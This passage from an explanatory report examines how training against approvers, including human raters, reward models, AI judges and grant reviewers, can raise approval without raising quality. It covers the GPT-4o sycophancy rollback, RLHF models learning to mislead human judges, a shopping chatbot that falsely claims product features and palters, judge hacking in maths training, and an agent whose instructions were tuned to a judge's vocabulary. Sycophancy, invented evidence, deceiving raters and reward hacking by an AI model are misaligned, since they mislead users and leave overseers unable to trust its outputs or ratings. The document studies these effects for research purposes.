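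In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the size of the gap in reward predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. Developers can use this penalty only if they can recognize when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. This is hardest on questions where raters are most likely to be wrong.

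### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update reached all users on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

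In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

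To help decide whether to release the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. But the measures in that test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model that training has made more flattering should do well on such a test.

OpenAI's other automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the results from users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

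This looks like a systematic bias that training amplified. It is good evidence that the problem can get past a major developer's checks, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no figures for how much the clicks contributed. Users who click on replies to their own messages also differ from paid raters, who usually judge answers to other people's questions and may have less reason to enjoy flattery.

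### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

A good argument can make people too ready to accept a wrong answer, even if nobody has trained the model to persuade them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a language model's answers were correct, with 25 people assigned to each kind of explanation. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was much higher when the explanation argued only for the answer, and lowest when it gave points for and against. Training on human approval could be expected to exploit this systematic bias.

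Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether it does. They used two tasks in which they could check whether the model's answer was right. In the first, a model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average.

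They then trained the models with rewards meant to resemble human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

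Finally, they hired people to judge answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 judges of the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The ten judges of the programs were computer science or engineering students, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Judges earned more when they were right.

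| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct after training, but judges approved them more often. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that judges approved (the false approval rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programming. In relative terms, judges approved wrong answers about 60% more often. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, judges of the reading task were wrong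 more than half the time.

The judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they hadn't become careless. In each of the three comparisons, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. One of its programs passed all the tests a judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed a judge's first test.

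These judges were fresh reviewers, since none of them had supplied ratings for the training. They gave higher marks, but the answers were no better. In the experiment on revising conference papers, by contrast, a fresh AI reviewer's higher scores indicated real improvement. A fresh reviewer protects against errors that only the original approver makes, but not against errors that both make.

### What the re-examination found

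Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) wanted to build on this experiment, so they first reran the training for the reading task with the general reward model. Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. But their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions, which led them to look more closely at the code.

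They found two serious problems. First, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), from an average of about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward model never received the story. It scored the argument using only the question and the two possible answers.

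The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check its answer. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. Any approver would be easy to fool in these conditions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories. They had to replace Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

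Chandna and colleagues ran a further test that makes the cause less clear. They kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the exploitation had disappeared even with the shortened stories. They take this to mean that the original result was fragile. But the original claim was that judges approved more answers without the answers getting better, and accuracy close to chance is compatible with that. Only human judges could have shown whether the new model's wrong answers had become more persuasive, and the researchers didn't repeat the human evaluation.

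They also tested only one of the three combinations of task and reward, but they expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it didn't receive the story either. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They thought these faults might explain part of the programming result but would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they think the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

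The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and they said many companies also shorten texts to save computing power. They had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they still regard the deception as unintended.

The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing. Someone with three minutes can look up a quotation in the story, as the human judges could, but the reward model couldn't check anything. The paper also presented its training as standard practice without mentioning that it withheld or shortened the stories. Still, false approval by real judges did rise for the models the team trained, which shows that a model adapting to a poor stand-in for human judgment can learn persuasion that also works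 on people.

Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns to persuade when it can't get the answer right or isn't rewarded for doing so. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers became more accurate and the wrong ones misled people much less often. Chandna and colleagues got better answers even when they used a reward model trained on general preferences, once the reward model had the text it needed to check them.

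### When the model knows the answer and the rater doesn't

In the reading task, the model usually lacked the facts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the model has facts that the rater lacks. A chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products and needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of the products' features, with some entries blank, and the customer has to ask it about the features.

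The raters during training were simulated customers, played by a larger language model. They picked the better of two conversations before finding out whether the product met their needs. As training went on, their satisfaction rose while the real benefit to them fell. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely told the customer that two of the products had 8K resolution.

The researchers trained a second chatbot on ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their purchase. They then tested both chatbots on 200 real people. The benefit in the table is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

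| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, even though the first left them worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second.

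In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the first kind of training had affected the chatbot's honesty. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied what the chatbot's table listed for the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's table gave | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
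| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot claimed that a product had the feature about seven times as often when it did as when it didn't. After training, the ratio was only 1.4. If half of the products have the feature and the table is complete, the chatbot's claim would be true 88% of the time before training and 59% of the time after.

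The chatbot didn't seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had moved further from its beliefs than its beliefs had moved from the facts. It could have answered correctly, but telling a customer that the cheapest product was unsuitable earned a lower rating.

After training, the chatbot also did more *paltering*, which means saying something true in order to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The benefit was 0.89 lower in conversations with paltering than in similar conversations without it, compared with 0.49 lower before training. A rater who checks only whether each statement is true would miss paltering.

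The chatbots adapted to their approver, but the approver was simulated. The chatbots were small, and the researchers chose scenarios in which honesty would often disappoint the customer, so the figures don't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. In a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, the same chatbots showed increases in misleading language of only around 8–10% after the training. The researchers used another language model to identify such language. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the judges agreed only slightly with one another.

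Rating the outcome worked because the chatbot could no longer earn a high rating just by raising the customer's hopes. In the loan experiment with MONA, rewarding a real result had the opposite effect, because the model could influence that result by passing on hidden information. In the shop, the chatbot can influence which product the customer buys, but not whether a television has 8K resolution. Showing raters what happened is therefore most useful when the model can't improve the apparent result without improving the real one. Someone must also be able to observe or simulate the outcome in time for the rating, which is difficult for advice whose effects take years to appear.

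## Models optimized against AI judges

Experiments with human judges usually evaluate a model only before and after training, because every judgment takes someone's time. An AI judge can make millions of judgments if necessary, so it can rate every answer at every stage of training. If researchers know the right answers and hide them from the judge, they can track both the judge's approval and the model's accuracy throughout training and see when the two diverge.

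### The first curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In place of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model for a small reward model's score, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

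The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was approximately

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

In these formulas, α mainly determines how fast true value rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization erodes the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

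With best-of-n, the decline can be very slow. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would disappear at about five million. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further, because each update starts from the result of the last one.

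Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, since true value would then keep rising with the reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal effects. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

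Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later also found over-optimization in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of preference data in half and trained one reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's.

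Gao and colleagues hadn't found a neat rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest achievable gain in true value grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(K, log M)).

Optimizing harder helps only until K reaches about log M, and then only more data helps. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. By their fitted curve, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to about 10,000 helps as much as increasing it from 10,000 to 300,000. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

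All of this depends on treating the gold model's scores as the truth, but a gold model can be exploited too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that reason before scoring earned high scores from a gold-standard judge by producing misleading outputs. These outputs also scored well on a common benchmark. Questions with checkable answers avoid this problem.

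### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had approved and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 new questions.

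Let A be the model's accuracy, F the false approval rate, and R the false rejection rate, meaning the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge's pass rate, the share of all answers it approves, is

pass rate = A × (1 − R) + (1 − A) × F.

Subtracting A gives the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy:

gap = (1 − A) × F − A × R.

Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time. The judge approved 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of the right ones, so the gap between the pass rate and accuracy was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. Training raised the pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, which widened the gap to 0.74. More than two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training.

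When Zhou used the original, untrained judge on a sample of 128 questions, its false approval rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the judge hadn't simply become more lenient. The wrong answers it approved had become shorter and were neatly set out, but contained bad arithmetic. When Zhou ran the same training with rewards for correct answers instead of approved ones, the gap barely changed and accuracy rose by three points, so the cause was the judge's ratings, not the training method.

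The effect doesn't appear in every run. With a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but didn't rise in the other two.

### Why the model has to be wrong often

Since F can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − A. If a model is right 90% of the time, even a judge that approves everything overstates the model's accuracy by only 10 percentage points.

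| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | False approval rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Maths, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Maths, 4B model, reasoning allowed | 84% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Factual questions, 4B model | 89% | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

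When the model could reason, the judge still approved more than half of its wrong answers. The gap between the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy was small because the model gave few wrong answers. A developer who saw only that gap might trust the judge on harder problems, where the same weakness would let through far more wrong answers. On the factual questions, the judge approved slightly fewer answers than were correct.

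In the main experiment, Zhou deliberately made the model inaccurate by turning off its reasoning and having it return only an answer and a brief trace. The same model got 93% of these problems right when it solved them as a judge. The experiment simulates tasks that are still too hard for a model, so the gap of 0.74 is not a forecast for ordinary training on school maths.

Zhou found a similar effect on programming problems without suppressing reasoning. A 1.7B model wrote 16 programs for each problem and chose among them using its own ratings. Going from 1 program to 16 widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

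In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on school maths against a range of judges, in 12 model-judge pairings. The models could show their working. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any of them. In one answer that a judge approved, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

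Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the judges may not be why the smaller model failed to improve. The judges did affect how much harm training did. The models had less success against judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. The smaller model's accuracy started at 33% and ended there with a 7B judge, but fell to 2% with a 1B judge.

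### Why a panel of judges didn't fix it

Zhou also tried a panel of three judges from different developers. The panel approved an answer only if all three judges did. If the judges' errors were independent, the panel's false approval rate would be the product of the three individual rates.

| False approval rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
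| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel, if errors were independent | 24% | 47% |
| Panel, actual | 44% | 55% |

Before training, the panel approved nearly twice as many wrong answers as independent judges would have, because the three tended to overrate the same ones. Training then raised all three rates, although only the Qwen judge had taken part in it. By the end, each judge approved so many wrong answers that even independent errors would have let almost half of them through. (The table shows the least affected of three runs. Across all three, the panel approved 65% of wrong answers after training.)

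Zhou argues that a judge without the correct answer can only rate how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge of this kind becomes more likely to approve them. Changing how the panel counts votes can't solve this if an extra approval never counts against an answer.

Using the panel's verdict as the training reward didn't help either. The panel's false approval rate rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't improve. A larger Qwen model served as a fresh reviewer, and its false approval rate rose from 56% to 85%.

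Shared errors also limit how much bigger panels can help. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. In the main test, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could never raise that above 1/0.39, or 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

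Kohli counted the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training didn't eliminate the shared errors.

### Answering before judging

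In Zhou's test, a judge told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure still approved 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the model's answer as approved only if they matched. The false approval rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the model's answer the whole time.

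That test used 128 questions, so 0.012 is about one wrong answer. But Zhou also ran a test on all 1,319 questions with the model's answer hidden from the judge entirely. The false approval rate was about the same, and the judge still approved 97% of right answers.

Under this rule, the judge can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it works independently and solves a share S of the problems that the model gets wrong, then

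F ≤ 1 − S.

The judge solved 93% of the problems on its own, so solving them independently would have kept its false approval rate to about 7% at most. The actual rate was 71.9%, about ten times that, so the judge could not have been solving the problems independently when Zhou only told it to. Seeing the model's answer must have influenced it.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from answering first, because the rule also replaces the judge's opinion with a mechanical comparison. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could also write up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the benefit may come from the extra room for reasoning.

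Zhou also used the judge's hidden-answer verdicts as the training reward. In three runs, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat. A model may therefore not become more accurate even when wrong answers earn no reward.

The method also depends on the judge's ability. On the programming problems, committing to its own solution first reduced an 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 when it chose among 16 programs. The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and answering first increased its gap from 0.59 to 0.64. With exact matching, a judge rejects every right answer that it can't find itself, so it can't reward a model for solving problems beyond the judge's ability. Many tasks also have no single answer to match. For example, two good research plans may have little in common.

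### Small doses of known answers

A judge that eventually fails can still be useful for a while. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school maths, with a reward based on how likely the model was to reply "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the real answers. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the model's reasoning became formulaic and empty. Averaging the ratings of four judges didn't prevent the collapse.

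This resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but Zhou and Wang found no clear rise. The most likely reason is that this model had a lot of unused ability and could solve most of the problems once it learned to work through them. Zhou's format prevented that, and Wang's models gained little even from correct rewards.

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the correct answers to a small share of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and fell only slightly when it was 1%.

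Checking so few questions may be enough partly because the reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which heavily penalizes a clear "No". Suppose a right answer always gets a probability of 90%, while a persuasive wrong answer gets 99% on an unchecked question and 0.1% on a checked one, where the judge has the correct answer. The wrong answer's reward is then about 0.1 higher than the right one's on an unchecked question and 6.8 lower on a checked one, so its average reward is lower once more than about 1.4% of questions are checked. If the reward were the probability itself, that threshold would be about 9%.

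The experiment tested one model on one kind of question, and the checked questions were similar to the rest. If developers knew the answers only to easier questions, a model might learn to answer those correctly and still give persuasive wrong answers to the harder ones.

### An agent tuned to its judge

A system can adapt to its judge even if nobody retrains the underlying model. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise its scores. In one case, an AI agent reviewed documents for problems and explained its findings, and a judge compared the explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain vocabulary, so the rewriting model added an instruction to use it in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the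 agent was no better at identifying problems.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality. Four rounds of changes to its scoring guide did not help, but making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 43% to 52%. In an early prototype, the optimizing model deleted the scoring guide, the judge stopped producing usable scores, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Those 3s were closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the system selected that version as the best.

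These results come from single runs, mostly on small test sets, with one family of models. A model also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code projects. The results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### What may not carry over to people

People are probably harder to optimize against than these judges. Training can query a fixed model without limit, and the model doesn't learn from being fooled. A person's ratings vary from day to day, and a person can look things up, ask a colleague or become suspicious. The judges in Zhou's and Wang's experiments were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges might be harder to exploit.

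People's mistakes may overlap less too. By Kohli's measure, human panels were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, compared with a little over two for the AI panel. But this comparison favours people because it treated the majority human answer as correct, so mistakes that most people made weren't counted.

The answer-first remedy may be harder to apply to people. A model can solve a school maths problem in seconds, but a reviewer who had to write a research plan before reading each proposal could review very few.

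These differences offer less protection when developers train a reward model on people's ratings, because the language model then optimizes against the reward model rather than directly against people. Gao and colleagues measured only the errors a reward model makes in predicting its labels. When people supply the labels, any mistakes they make add to those errors.

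## Averages, champions, lotteries and limits on search

An organization that can't get better ratings can still change how it uses the ones it has. Most funders and conferences average several ratings and choose the options with the highest averages. A few let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the average, and others draw lots. AI researchers have proposed similar limits on how hard a system searches for a high rating.

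### One enthusiastic reviewer

Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has let each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme guarantee funding for one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think. The US National Science Foundation calls this power a *golden ticket* and proposed trials of it in its 2027 budget request.

The case for golden tickets is that averaging favours proposals nobody dislikes. If one reviewer understands an unusual idea and three don't, averaging their scores obscures what that reviewer knows. Panels may also be too cautious, since reviewers tend to mark down work far from their own and one negative review can weigh heavily in a group. If a few unusual projects succeed enormously, a funder could do well by backing proposals with an enthusiastic reviewer, even if most of them fail. Lone supporters are also fairly common. In Swiss data that Wang examined,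 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line.

Choosing a proposal because one reviewer champions it risks the winner's curse. A lone supporter may know something the others don't, but may also be the reviewer who happened to overrate the proposal. In the normal model with equally reliable reviewers, the average contains all the information in the scores about true value. The gap between the highest score and the second-highest then depends only on the reviewers' errors, so choosing by that gap is no better than a lottery.

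In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang tested this on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared several rules for choosing which rejected papers to rescue, using each to pick the same number of papers, equal to 10% of the number accepted. Wang measured lone enthusiasm as the gap between a paper's two highest scores, adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. Wang then ranked each paper's citations over two years against those of other submissions from the same year.

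| How the rule chose papers | Average citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Most lone enthusiasm | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Ranking by average score beat backing lone enthusiasm by 7.75 percentile points. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than 5 points, and by that standard lone enthusiasm was equivalent to a lottery. The lottery was easy to match because it drew from all the rejected papers, including the worst. When there were half as many places, the estimate was too imprecise to establish equivalence.

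The highest single score did nearly as well as the average, but this is weak support for champions, because papers with one very high score usually have a high average too. If four reviewers each have a reliability of 0.26, as at NeurIPS, then under the normal model, ranking by the highest score should give about 84% of the benefit of ranking by the average. The observed figure was 85%. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above that year's acceptance threshold. Their citations differed by 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

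Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The pattern held under three assumptions about the others, but lone supporters might have been right about exactly the missing papers. Average citations are also a poor measure of rare breakthroughs, which are the main reason for having golden tickets. No reviewer in this study used a real ticket, and someone with only one per round might save it for a proposal they know something about that the scores wouldn't show. Researchers could test this with Villum's own records, but the published study of its programme relied on interviews and surveys.

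*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined 227 funded biomedical applications. Those with better average scores led to more citations, while disagreement between reviewers made no difference. But when reviewers disagreed, it was usually because one of them was harsh. Applications with one supporter and several doubters rarely get funded, so the study provides little evidence about champions.

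A golden ticket is also easier to exploit than an average. If each of five reviewers would approve 2% of bad proposals, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of bad proposals will appeal to at least one reviewer. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits the damage, but an applicant who writes to please reviewers, or an AI system trained to do so, still needs to persuade only one of them.

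### Drawing lots near the funding line

Reviewers often can't separate the applications just above the funding line from those just below it. The Swiss National Science Foundation began drawing lots in some of these cases in 2019, for junior fellowships, and in 2022 it introduced a statistical method for deciding which proposals enter the draw. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the method. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality from its scores, allowing for how harsh each panel member is. It then calculates the proposal's expected rank:

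expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is at least as good.

The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The foundation can then fund proposals whose whole range is better than the funding line, reject those whose whole range is worse, and draw lots among the rest. The panel still decides whether to hold the lottery.

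Heyard and colleagues applied this to 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in 2020, with enough money to fund 32. Three panels would not have needed a lottery. Each of the other two would have drawn lots to choose two of four proposals, so chance would have decided only four of the 32 awards. The researchers used 50% ranges instead of the usual 95% because lotteries are controversial and wider ranges would have put more proposals into the draw.

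Some funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council (since 2013) and the British Academy, have reviewers decide which applications are good enough and then choose the winners from among them by lottery.

In the normal model, the two designs lose very different amounts of value. Suppose a panel can fund 30 of every 100 applications and its ratings have a reliability of 0.5. If it funds the top 30, their average true value is about 0.82. If it funds the top 20 and draws the other ten by lot from the next 20, the average is 0.79, a loss of 4%, though lots decide a third of the awards. If it draws all 30 by lot from the top 40, the average falls to 0.68, a loss of 17%.

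*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder with a complete statistical model of its reviewers' errors never needs a lottery to get the best average result. A lottery's expected value is an average over the choices it might make, so it can't exceed the expected value of the best choice. This also applies to the Swiss method, which assumes such a model.

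A lottery makes more sense for a funder that doesn't trust any such model and wants to limit how badly it could do. Suppose it has one grant and two proposals, and knows only that either could be the better one. If it chooses one itself, it might be wrong, but a coin toss gives it a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever that is. Goldberg and colleagues designed a lottery on this principle. In their simulations, it did about as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case.

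Funders also use lotteries so that panels spend less time arguing over tiny differences, where bias can affect the result. But lotteries have cutoffs too. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could move a candidate's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score. In one example, four candidates competing for two places have chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

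### What happened when funders tried it

Most of the results so far concern who applies and who wins. The British Academy began using a lottery for its £10,000 research grants in 2022. According to Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on reporting in *Nature*, applications rose by about 70%, and the share from Asian applicants rose from 13% to 19%. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, in a conference paper on the academy's switch to a lottery, also found that the number of applicants rose overall, and especially among Asian and British Asian researchers. The academy's head told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that rejected applicants seemed to accept the result more readily.

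A German funder moved the lottery to the start of the process. Applicants are drawn at random to submit full applications, and reviewers then choose among those applications. Luebber, Krach and colleagues, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, compared results before and after the change. Huxiu reports that women's share of the winners rose from 38% to about 47% and that the estimated economic cost of the process fell by about 68%. A fair draw can't favour women, so the increase must come from who applied, how reviewers judged the smaller pool, or something else that changed at the same time.

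None of these comparisons shows whether lotteries fund better or worse research, but lotteries do make one part of that question easier to study. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the New Zealand lottery as a randomized trial and followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Because chance decided who won, the study could measure the effect of funding on a scientist's output, which is hard to separate from the applicant's quality in studies of ordinary grants. It couldn't test whether reviewers had shortlisted the right people.

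Lotteries may also change how applicants behave. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modeled scientists who choose how much research time to give up to write proposals. When few proposals can win, the science lost to writing them can be comparable to the science the grants pay for. In a lottery, applicants only have to qualify, and qualifying earns only a chance of funding, so they put in less effort. The funded projects are less valuable on average, but scientists waste less time.

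The numbers in Gross and Bergstrom's model don't come from data, so it shows only what could happen. But it suggests that lotteries can reduce approver error at its source, because applicants gain less from spending hours on presentation. This benefit would mostly disappear if AI tools let applicants produce a polished proposal with almost no effort, as they already do for cover letters.

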